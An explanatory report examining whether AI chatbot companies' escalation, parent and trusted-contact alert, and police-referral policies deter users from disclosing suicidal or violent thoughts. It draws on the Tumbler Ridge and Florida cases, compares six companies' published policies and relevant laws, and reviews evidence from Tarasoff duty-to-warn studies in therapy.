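# Do AI escalation and reporting policies deter users from disclosing risk?

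## What does it mean for a reporting rule to deter disclosure?

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs that a user may attempt suicide or attack someone. They send some of those conversations to human reviewers, and sometimes then alert a relative, a contact the user has chosen, or the police. Doctors and therapists have worked under comparable rules for decades, and critics of those rules have long warned that people who fear being reported will stop talking. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful or useful speech because they fear the consequences.

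Reporting a user and staying silent can both lead to bad outcomes. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. In September 2026 officers in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

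### The decision to tell

Telling a chatbot or a doctor "I am thinking of killing myself" may bring a person relief or help, but it may also set off events that she cannot stop. In *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal writes that she once hid her own suicidal thoughts to spare her parents blame and herself judgement. She writes that many others fear that whoever they tell will call the emergency number and that police will take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will, while some do not want anyone to stop them.

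How often people cite fear of consequences depends on who is asked and what they are asked to explain. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Asked why they had turned to AI, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to watch him if she were hospitalised. Yet only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, by contrast, 70% of therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist cited unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. The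 two figures can both be right, because the chatbot users were explaining why they turned to AI, while the therapy clients were explaining why they hid suicidal thoughts.

A little notation makes the decision easier to follow. Let *R* stand for what telling brings her in itself, such as relief or good advice. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the listener reports her, and *V* what a report would be worth to her: negative if she dreads it, positive if she would welcome it. If silence counts as zero, she tells when

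*R* + *pV* > 0.

With *R* at 2 and *V* at −20, she speaks as long as she puts the chance of a report below one in ten. Nobody in her position does this sum, but it separates the chance of a report from how bad the report would be, and a reporting rule can change either. A call to her sister and a police car outside the house may be equally likely and still have very different effects on what she types. *V* also varies widely between people. One reader of Freedenthal's essay wrote that, because of race, an alert about them could end fatally.

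She can also lower *p* by choosing milder words. Saying "I've been feeling low" gives her some of the relief with little of the risk.

### What the rules permit and what they require

Disclosure here means telling a person or a system about one's own suicidal or violent thoughts, abuse, illness or other danger. Confidentiality is the listener's duty to keep such things private, and in medicine it has always had limits. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a provider who believes in good faith that a patient poses a serious and imminent threat to herself or others may tell the police, relatives or anyone else able to lessen the danger, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services guidance page *Does HIPAA permit a doctor to contact a patient's family*. Many state laws go further and require such warnings.

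Mandatory reporting is a legal duty on professionals to tell an authority about certain facts, such as suspected child abuse. A duty to warn obliges a therapist to warn or protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. This duty originated in the case of Tatiana Tarasoff, who was killed by a student who had told his therapist that he meant to kill her. The therapist informed the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In the 1970s, California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must warn people in foreseeable danger, then reheard the case and broadened the duty to taking reasonable care to protect them. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) reports that 23 American states impose a duty by statute and 10 through court decisions, while 11 permit a warning without requiring one and 6 give no guidance.

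The conditions for reporting matter at least as much as whether it is required or only permitted. A requirement might deter disclosure more than a permission, since it takes the choice away from a listener whom the patient may trust. But most states that require reporting do so only when there is an identifiable victim and an imminent threat, and such a narrow duty may produce fewer reports than a broad permission given to a nervous professional.

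Cheon and colleagues point out that AI companies owe users no professional duty of confidentiality. Each company sets its own conditions for acting on what users disclose, but US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. In emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, the law on stored communications allows but does not require a provider to tell the authorities, though how directly that law applies to chatbots is unsettled. Escalation means any step beyond the automated reply to a risky conversation, from human review to a call to the police. An alert goes to a parent, a contact chosen by the user or a crisis service, and mainly leads to care. In a police referral, the company passes the conversation to law enforcement without being asked, and the user's words can become evidence against them.

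### Avoidance, withholding and switching

People who fear a report can avoid a service, withhold information from it, or switch to another, and readers' comments under Freedenthal's essay include all three responses. Avoidance means staying away from a service, or leaving it, because of what it may report. One reader would not tell a chatbot about a wish to die, not knowing what it would do with the information. Another stays in care but withholds, telling every health provider at the outset that any question about suicidal thoughts will get a stock denial. A third would switch to a privacy-oriented chatbot, or run a model on his own computer, if ChatGPT began notifying people. In a milder, actual case of switching, a participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude almost exclusively for mental health matters because of ChatGPT's reputation and what the participant saw as Anthropic's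 better data protections.

A study that measures only one of these responses can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 people tell the same assistant that they are having suicidal thoughts. The company then announces that it will refer such conversations to the police. Forty people carry on as before, and twenty keep using the assistant but stop mentioning suicide. Thirty switch to a rival that makes no reports and tell it about their suicidal thoughts instead. Ten stop using chatbots and tell nobody.

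| What a researcher counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People using the first assistant | 100 | 60 |
| People who mention suicide to the first assistant | 100 | 40 |
| People using any assistant | 100 | 90 |
| People who tell any listener | 100 | 70 |

The rule silenced thirty people. Someone with access only to the company's flagged conversations would put the number at sixty, and someone who surveyed chatbot use in general would put it at ten. The company might even mistake the drop in flagged conversations for a fall in suicidal thinking. Whether the thirty who switched are worse off depends on what they turned to instead, which could be a good friend or a model with no safeguards.

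Withholding also needs a careful definition, because people hide different things. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) drew on interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Ten withheld, disguised or otherwise protected personal details. One asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. All ten said these measures made them far more comfortable disclosing their feelings, so hiding a name may lead a person to say more about the danger. The fictional frame is a harder case, because it may also keep the assistant from recognising that the danger is real.

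### What people believe about the rule

The *p* in the inequality is the person's own estimate, so a rule she has never heard of cannot change it. In the mid-1990s, some American states required the names of people who tested positive for HIV to be reported to the health department. For the CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection*, interviewers asked at-risk people in nine states what their own state did. In the states that required names to be reported, 19% knew this and 60% said they did not know what their state did. A rule that so few people know about can directly deter only a minority, however many it would deter if everyone understood it.

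Misunderstanding a rule can also increase deterrence. In 2018 the US government moved to widen the "public charge" rule, under which officials may refuse permanent residency to immigrants likely to depend on public benefits. *One in Six Adults in California Immigrant Families Reported Avoiding Public Benefits* (Bernstein, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) analysed a survey from December 2019, two months before the wider rule took effect. In it, 17.7% of adults in these families said that they or a relative had avoided a benefit programme in the past year for fear of losing the chance of permanent residency. Of those who had heard of the rule, only 18.2% knew that enrolling a child in Medicaid, the public health insurance, would not count against the parents. The government restored the old guidance in March 2021, but Urban Institute's *Mixed Status Families and Immigrant Families with Children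 Continued Avoiding Safety Net* (2024) still found avoidance in 2023. Signing up for food aid is very different from disclosing suicidal thoughts, but in both cases frightened people who only partly understand a rule avoid more than it penalises.

Professionals also misunderstand the rules. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their state's duty to protect, and 41% wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act or the likelihood was uncertain. A patient who asked one of these psychologists about the limits of confidentiality would probably be told of a broader duty to warn than the law requires.

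So far, chatbot users seem to overestimate their privacy more often than they underestimate it. Seven of the 21 people in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* wrongly thought that health privacy law covered their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a 2026 survey by a company that sells privacy products, only 25% realised that law enforcement can subpoena AI conversations. If many users put *p* near zero, a police referral policy may deter few of them until an arrest makes the news, and then deter many at once. A study done before such an arrest would miss the later effect.

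### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is what people say they would do. When the CDC survey asked about the next twelve months, 84% of respondents said they would probably take an HIV test if they could do so anonymously. Without an anonymous option, the figure was 72% if nobody reported the results and 61% if the health department received names. So about half of the 23-point drop comes from losing anonymity, even when no names are reported. The CDC warned that stated intentions may not match behaviour, and cited other research in which name reporting had no significant effect on the use of publicly funded testing. Freedenthal's prediction that if ChatGPT starts notifying people "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it" is equally weak evidence, though it comes from someone who knows the field.

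The reasons people give for past choices are not much more reliable. Among untested men who have sex with men, 35% in name-reporting states and 11% elsewhere said worry about reporting was a factor in not testing. When it came to the main factor, 3% and 7% named this worry, a difference that could be due to chance.

Records of what people did, such as tests taken, appointments kept and words typed, are better evidence. They still need a comparison, because behaviour changes for many reasons besides a new rule. Difference-in-differences takes the change over time in places that adopted a rule and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not. The result is the effect of the rule only if behaviour in both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

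Evidence on deaths and injuries ranks highest because the rules exist to prevent harm, but it is also the hardest to get. According to Freedenthal, 0.3% of Americans who seriously consider suicide in a given year die by it. A rule that raised their death rate by a tenth would therefore add three deaths per 10,000 such people, an increase that ordinary variation could easily hide. A death rate also combines the people whom reports saved with the people whom the rule silenced, so it can show whether a policy did good on balance but not whether it kept anyone from disclosing.

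### Telling in order to be stopped

Some people would welcome a report, although the discussion so far has treated reports as unwelcome. Someone who cannot bring herself to phone a friend or walk into a hospital may tell a listener because she expects the listener to act. *V* is positive for her, so a rule that makes intervention more likely gives her a reason to speak. Strict confidentiality would remove that reason.

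There is little direct evidence. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible AI replies to a user who is thinking of suicide and partly wants to go through with it. Acknowledging the user and then showing crisis resources ranked highest. Participants disagreed about immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year preferred crisis resources or a handoff to continued conversation by an average of 1.30 ranks. Among those with two or more markers of risk, the difference was only 0.07 ranks, which is close to no preference. This measure combines a hotline number with a live handoff, so it provides little evidence about the handoff alone.

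A fifth of the sample is enough to take the wish for intervention seriously. It may also be an underestimate, because everyone in the sample had already turned to a chatbot, most often to avoid burdening anyone, while people who want someone to step in can go straight to a person. But a ranking of replies doesn't show that anybody discloses *because* a handoff might follow, and connecting a user to a counsellor is much gentler than sending her words to the police.

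If both kinds of people exist, averages can be misleading. A rule could prompt ten people to disclose and deter ten others, leaving the total number of disclosures unchanged.

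## When do AI assistants alert family, friends or the police?

Each AI company sets its own rules for when it may alert others about a conversation and whom it alerts. Users have to piece these rules together from privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices that do not always agree. OpenAI also loosened its criteria for police referral some time before it updated the public notice describing them.

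### From the flag to the police

Cheon and colleagues split the route to the police into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. During the conversation, only the model responds, though the company keeps the text on its servers. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to point suicidal users towards crisis lines at this stage, but the company admitted in October 2025 that ChatGPT failed to do so 9% of the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

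In the detection stage, an automated system scans conversations for signs of danger or broken rules and flags those that show them. An employee reads a flagged conversation only at the review stage. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged words, the surrounding exchanges and the user's pattern of behaviour, and they can ban the account.

After review, the company may alert family or friends or refer the case to the police. Its involvement usually ends once it sends an alert. In a police referral, officers receive all or part of the conversation along with account information. They can then pass both to prosecutors and courts, which shifts the purpose from preventing harm to punishing someone. The company decides how much to send but doesn't control what investigators do with it.

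So the *p* in the earlier inequality, the chance of a report as the user sees it, stands for several separate chances. A user ashamed of her thoughts might mind a stranger on a review team reading them, even if nothing further happened, while another user might fear only the police.

### OpenAI's rules before and after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account but did not refer the user to the police, according to a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

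On 26 August 2025, OpenAI explained its approach publicly in *Helping people when they need it most*. A small team would review the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. But the company said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect users' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI the same week.

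Under that notice, a user who wrote about killing herself could expect to be referred to a crisis line and not to the police, though the word "currently" meant this could change. If she wrote about killing someone else, she could expect a police referral only if reviewers thought the attack was imminent.

The shooting happened in February 2026. Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that the company had already been changing its criteria for several months, with advice from mental health, behavioural and policing experts. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police.

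OpenAI also admitted in the letter that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching repeat violators had missed. The company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban was evidently a weak substitute for a referral to police, though nobody can know whether a tip in June 2025 would have led them to prevent an attack eight months later.

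OpenAI published the looser criteria in *Our commitment to community safety* on 28 April 2026. In the August notice, the company had written that it "may" refer imminent threats. It now wrote that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and added that the target, means and timing need not be explicit.

These two changes fit together awkwardly, because when a user has given no date, reviewers have to infer from something else that the attack is imminent. OpenAI has not published what they should look for. The notice mentions an in-depth investigation with "structured criteria" for the more serious cases, but Cheon and colleagues found no document that sets out those criteria. They say the change lowers the chance of missing an attacker who keeps the details to himself, but warn that it may lead OpenAI to refer people for what they might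 do, when their conversations reveal no plan. In 2025, a user who typed that she could kill her manager could be fairly confident that OpenAI would not pass on an outburst without a plan, but since April 2026 she has had to guess how reviewers will interpret it.

Some referrals need no such guesswork. According to an OECD incident database entry, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI in August 2026 after he repeatedly entered detailed plans to murder his former girlfriend, and police arrested him. The case might well have met the older standard too, because it involved a named victim and a detailed plan.

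### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

While OpenAI was expanding police referrals for threats to others, it was building a separate system for users in distress. In September 2025, it promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to introduce parental controls within a month. Parents may receive an alert about a teenager's high-risk conversation but do not get the full transcript, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

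OpenAI added Trusted Contact in May 2026. The feature lets a user name someone to be notified when the user may need more support, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. Meta, which runs the assistant Meta AI, introduced its own parent alerts in July 2026.

Who chooses the recipient matters a good deal. A Trusted Contact user has picked a sister or a friend in advance, so for her *V*, the value of a report, may be close to zero or even positive. The feature could suit people who tell in order to be stopped, because they can arrange beforehand for somebody to hear about it. A teenager whose parents have switched on alerts has not chosen who receives them. An adult who named a contact while she was doing well may also soften her words when she is struggling, because she knows who would get the message.

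Taken together, the two systems make OpenAI's published position on suicide milder than many people fear. Some readers who commented on Freedenthal's essay imagined police at the door. OpenAI's safety notices describe referring users to a crisis line, perhaps sending an alert, and involving police only for threats to others. A suicidal user who avoids ChatGPT because she expects police would be reacting to a policy that OpenAI has publicly said it does not have. None of the other large companies has made the same promise, so she would have less reassurance elsewhere.

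### The Florida arrest and Anthropic's terms

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, the 30-year-old Florida woman reported by Anthropic allegedly typed her threat to shoot up the sheriff's office. About twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, recounts both messages from local coverage of the arrest report.

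Investigators wrote that Anthropic's system monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. It passed the messages to a human review team because of their severity, and the team told the police. Deputies arrested the woman at her home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary", and warned the public that users are never truly anonymous. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The court appointed a public defender and scheduled an arraignment for 2 November. News outlets have not widely reported what happened there, and the charge remains an allegation.

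The case may depend on whether the threat reached another person, a question that hardly arises with ordinary threats. Some threat statutes apply only if the accused sent the threat to another person or put it where another person could see it. Cheon and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether words typed only to an AI qualify. In Florida, the first people to read the messages seem to have been Anthropic's reviewers. If a court decided that this was enough, a private outburst would have become a crime because the company reviewed it for safety. For a frightened user, that would make *V* much worse, because a referral could bring a prosecution for the words themselves as well as a visit from the police.

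Anthropic's policy on government requests has an exception for emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. Dellinger suggests that the Florida messages met that standard, but that policy is about answering the authorities when they ask. The company's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, is broader. It lets Anthropic share data with the police when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", and it does not require the harm to be imminent. Elsewhere in its terms, Anthropic reserves the decision to its sole discretion. A user who had read only the policy on government requests would think the threshold is higher than it is.

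### What six companies disclose

Cheon and colleagues collected such documents in October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok. They analysed 27 of them, including privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and policies on government requests. They judged them against eight criteria, which they based largely on HIPAA's exception for serious threats, California's rules for psychotherapists, and the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, the US law on when providers may hand over stored messages.

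On their account, a justified referral concerns serious harm to life or physical safety. The harm should be imminent and the target identifiable, unless the company has published a narrow exception. A person should decide based on facts in the conversation, using factors that users can look up beforehand. The company should explain the whole procedure in advance and send the police only what they need. The authors recommend, but don't insist, that self-harm cases go to someone other than the police and that the company tell the user about a referral once the danger has passed. They also ask the state to control separately whether prosecutors may use the conversation to punish the user for what it contains.

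Imminence was the most difficult requirement to set. All three sets of rules include it in some form, but a strict version would rule out an alert about a user who has bought a weapon and scouted a location but not set a date. The paper therefore allows an exception when the means and preparations are concrete and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. OpenAI's April notice also relaxes the requirement, but it doesn't list any facts that must be present instead.

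The companies' published grounds for a referral vary widely:

| Company | Risks that may lead to disclosure | Who decides | Are police referrals limited to threats to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others | Trained staff | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated | No |
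| Meta | Emergencies, protection of rights and property, fraud and other situations | Not stated | No |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, users or the public | Not stated | Names no recipient |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | Names no recipient |

OpenAI comes out best, but only if its narrower safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy. The privacy policy still allows sharing data with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes, and no document explains which of the two prevails. Three authors scored the companies independently, and all three at first took the broad provisions as the real scope. They then agreed to give priority to provisions written specifically about referral, and rescored the seven judgements this affected. Without that principle, no company would count as having narrowed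 its referrals. All three scorers agreed on 41 of the final 48 judgements, which is good evidence that they applied the principle consistently but doesn't show which document OpenAI would follow.

However the policies are read, no company requires that the target be identifiable, and none specifies which facts must emerge before it calls the police. None promises to tell users after referring them, although five of the six have a principle of notifying users when a government requests their data. If the police look into a mistaken referral and drop it without telling the user, the user may never find out about it or have a chance to contest it.

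A company may have safeguards that its policy doesn't mention. Anthropic's documents do not commit the company to human review before a referral, but investigators in Florida described such a review. The study measures what users can find out, which matters more for deterrence than what companies do internally.

Cheon and colleagues think that publishing specific criteria may reduce the chilling effect, since people who don't know what triggers a report may withhold even things that would not trigger one. That seems plausible for users who already worry about reports. It is less obvious for the many who assume their chats are private, because a clear, prominent rule would raise their *p* from near zero. A would-be attacker could also use a precise list to work out what to leave out.

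### What the law permits and requires

No general American statute requires an AI company to report a user who threatens suicide or murder. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act only permits a report. A duty to potential victims similar to the *Tarasoff* duty has so far only been proposed for AI companies.

Police can also request a user's conversations, and different rules then apply. OpenAI answers government requests only when they come with valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). Police can therefore obtain conversations from a user who has never triggered a flag.

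The first state laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California (SB 243) in January 2026. Both require operators to have a crisis protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Neither law, as enacted, requires operators to tell the police or a relative about a particular user. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis notices they gave to users. That count will not show how many users they reported to anyone else.

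Canada may require a stronger crisis response. Clause 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot would also have to direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a human being.

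The clause does not require the operator to contact the service itself, and none of the bill's chatbot clauses require it to tell the police. But Clause 52 obliges operators to implement any further measures the government sets by regulation for the same situations, and these might conceivably include a reporting duty.

Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). As drafted, though, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attacker's account. At most, it would have required ChatGPT to break off the conversation and suggest a crisis service, and only if the user had expressed an intention to do serious harm.

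An interruption could also deter disclosure, even if nobody reports anything. Someone who learns that saying "suicide" ends the conversation may avoid the word next time. The bill would at least make the rule easier to discover, because operators would have to publish guidelines on how they handle such situations.

Bill C-34 is not yet law. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and MPs debated it at second reading in October. The Commons heritage committee began its hearings in the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The minister's party has a majority, so he will largely decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument so far has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech.

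### How many users do companies report?

AI companies largely don't disclose how many conversations they refer to the police or how often those referrals are mistaken, according to a 2026 paper by Christakis that Cheon and colleagues cite. Journalists have kept a rough tally. Tom's Hardware counted the conversation behind the September arrest as at least the third to reach the police since August, in a story reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

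Clause 58 of Bill C-34 would make each chatbot operator submit a safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission, including its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications it made. The operator would have to publish the plan, except for the circumstances of each case and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Accredited researchers could ask the commission for access to some of the underlying data, but the inventory they could choose from does not include conversation transcripts. The required count covers only suspected risks to another person, so an operator would not have to include cases where it sent the police to a suicidal user.

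Suicidal users are probably the largest group with a stake in these rules. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each of them would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI cites privacy as its reason for not referring these cases to the police, but the number of cases alone would make individual referral very hard.

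There are only a handful of known referrals among hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that the chance of being referred is tiny for almost everybody. But this count is biased because reporters usually learn of a referral through an arrest. It leaves out the cases that police looked into and dropped, which would include most mistaken referrals.

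## Did duty-to-warn laws make therapy patients say less?

American therapists have worked under a duty to warn or protect since the 1970s, long enough for a large effect on patients to show. One economist has linked the duty to a rise of about 5% in homicides. Patients hiding violent thoughts could explain the rise, but so could therapists turning violent patients away.

### The judges' rival forecasts

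In October 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged that he had told his psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a woman, and that the psychologist could readily have identified her although Poddar didn't name her. According to their complaint, the psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital, but officers detained him, thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. They also alleged that the head of psychiatry then asked for the psychologist's letter to the police back, ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and stopped any further attempt at commitment. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether the parents could sue.

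*Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) recounts that Poddar never returned to therapy after the police released him. In its first ruling, in 1974, the court held that the police could be liable, partly because their bungled detention had driven him out of treatment. It dropped that holding two years later. So the judges knew of at least one patient who left therapy after being reported, although he had made his threat before anyone reported him.

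The duty in the 1976 ruling applies even to a therapist who missed the danger but should have seen it by professional standards. Lawyers for the university and the American Psychiatric Association warned that violence-prone people would stay away from therapy, a forecast the majority called "dubious". In an earlier case, lawyers had said that psychotherapy could not survive if courts could compel therapists to reveal some of what patients told them, and the judges saw no sign that it had suffered. They added that since 1965 California's evidence law had not protected therapy conversations when disclosure was necessary to prevent danger, so patients had not had complete secrecy even before the ruling.

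Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted "a net increase in violence". He expected some potentially violent people to avoid treatment and others to come but hide what mattered, and he thought a warning would destroy the trust of those who did speak. He also expected therapists to protect themselves by committing more patients to hospital. To support the claim that patients would hide things, he cited a survey published in 1962 in which five of every seven people said they would be less likely to disclose fully to a psychiatrist without an assurance of confidentiality. The survey recorded only stated intentions, and its question was about having no assurance at all, whereas *Tarasoff* kept the assurance with an exception for serious danger. Neither side had data on what patients actually did when a therapist had a duty to warn.

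### How the states split

States took about three decades to divide into those that require a warning, those that permit one and those that have no rule. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, dated each state's law and separately classified four states where courts had only signalled that they would impose a duty in a suitable case. The Texas Supreme Court read the state's statute as permitting a warning but not requiring one. Virginia's courts rejected the *Tarasoff* duty outright in 1995.

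Lawyers don't always agree on which state belongs in which group. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* lists nine of Edwards's 11 permissive jurisdictions, including Texas, Florida and New York, as having statutes that frame the duty purely as a duty to warn. It also lists Kansas, which Edwards codes as having no law. Courts have disagreed too. In the 76 cases reviewed in *Court responses to Tarasoff statutes* (2004), some judges found that their state's statute created a duty, while others found that it did not. By then, 23 states had passed *Tarasoff* statutes covering psychiatrists. Even within California, the duty changed from protecting to warning and back again, according to *Back to the Past in California*.

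California's 1985 statute also reduced the legal risk to therapists of not asking patients about violence. The 1976 ruling applied even to therapists who missed a danger they should have spotted. Under the statute, the patient must have communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Patients whose therapists never raise the subject may not mention wanting to hurt someone because nobody asked them.

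### What therapists said had changed

Toni Pryor Wise surveyed psychotherapists for the *Stanford Law Review* about a year after the ruling and published the results in 1978. According to Edwards, a quarter of them reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. Rosenhan and colleagues report that 16% of the therapists in her survey said the decision had led them to avoid exploring dangerousness with patients. The earliest figures therefore include reluctance among therapists as well as patients.

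In 1980, Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch ran a wider survey of psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight metropolitan areas. It included therapists outside California, which allowed a rough comparison. Willingness to warn a victim had grown since 1975 in both groups, but more among Californians. Edwards also cites their finding that psychologists had become 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital involuntarily, as Clark had predicted. The comparison between Californian and other therapists is decent evidence that the ruling changed what therapists were prepared to do, but there is no similar comparison for patients.

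The fullest survey is the one by Rosenhan and colleagues, who wrote to psychiatrists and psychologists in California in January 1987. They got 872 replies, a response rate of 47%. Several of their questions resembled Wise's, so the answers can be set side by side:

| Share of therapists who | A year after the ruling | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Were more afraid of lawsuits | 56% | 49% |
| Focused more on dangerousness in therapy | 27% | 37% |
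| Consulted other professionals more | 33% | 41% |
| Had changed how they kept records | 28% | 32% |
| Thought confidentiality should never be breached | 26% | 8% |

Only two of the 872 therapists had ever been sued under *Tarasoff*, but about half were more afraid of lawsuits because of it. Before the ruling, half of the therapists in Wise's survey who treated potentially dangerous patients had warned a victim, a family or the police at least once.

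In 1987, Rosenhan and colleagues asked therapists whether patients seemed reluctant to divulge certain information once they knew that the therapist might discuss their case with a third party. About 13% answered yes, 47% answered "yes, somewhat", and 40% had noticed no reluctance. These figures don't show a rise from Wise's 25%, because the 1987 question covered any sensitive information and only patients who already knew about the limits of confidentiality. When asked whether a patient had ever left for fear of a breach, 72% of therapists said no.

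Both surveys are weak evidence because they asked therapists about patients instead of asking the patients themselves. Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the damage, since they wanted to end their liability. But therapists may also have missed some of the damage, because they can't tell a patient who hides violent thoughts well from one who has none.

The 1987 survey suggests that many patients did not learn of the rule early enough for it to keep them from disclosing a threat. Only 22% of therapists always told patients that the therapist might have to contact a third party. Among psychiatrists, 12% generally raised this at the outset, while 75% raised it when a patient threatened violence. A warning at that point could lead patients to hide later thoughts or leave therapy, but it could not deter the first disclosure. Only patients who had already heard of the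 rule elsewhere could have withheld that first threat because of it.

Whether therapists lost patients over confidentiality seems to have had little to do with when they discussed its limits, though Rosenhan and colleagues thought the timing mattered. Of the therapists who felt they had lost a patient for this reason, 50% discussed the limits when a patient threatened harm and 26% at the outset. Among all the therapists surveyed, the figures were 51% and 27%. This comparison depends on reading the first two percentages as shares of the therapists who felt they had lost a patient, which seems right because the percentages for all four occasions add up to 100.

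A better test would vary the promise of confidentiality and measure what people then reveal. Rosenhan and colleagues cite one such study, by the sociologist Eleanor Singer in 1978. She found that assuring people of confidentiality had a small but significant effect on their willingness to take part in a social survey, and some evidence that it improved answers to sensitive questions. Her participants were answering an interviewer's questions rather than seeking treatment, so the result transfers poorly to patients who need help. Still, the small effect suggests that Clark's five in seven is a poor guide to how many people would actually hold back.

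### The homicide study

Edwards tested Clark's prediction about violence directly. He used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to calculate each state's homicide rate and asked whether it rose after the state adopted a duty. The method extends difference-in-differences to many states that changed their laws in different years. In simplified form, his equation for a given state and year is

ln(*h*) = α*m* + β*d* + controls + state effect + year effect + error

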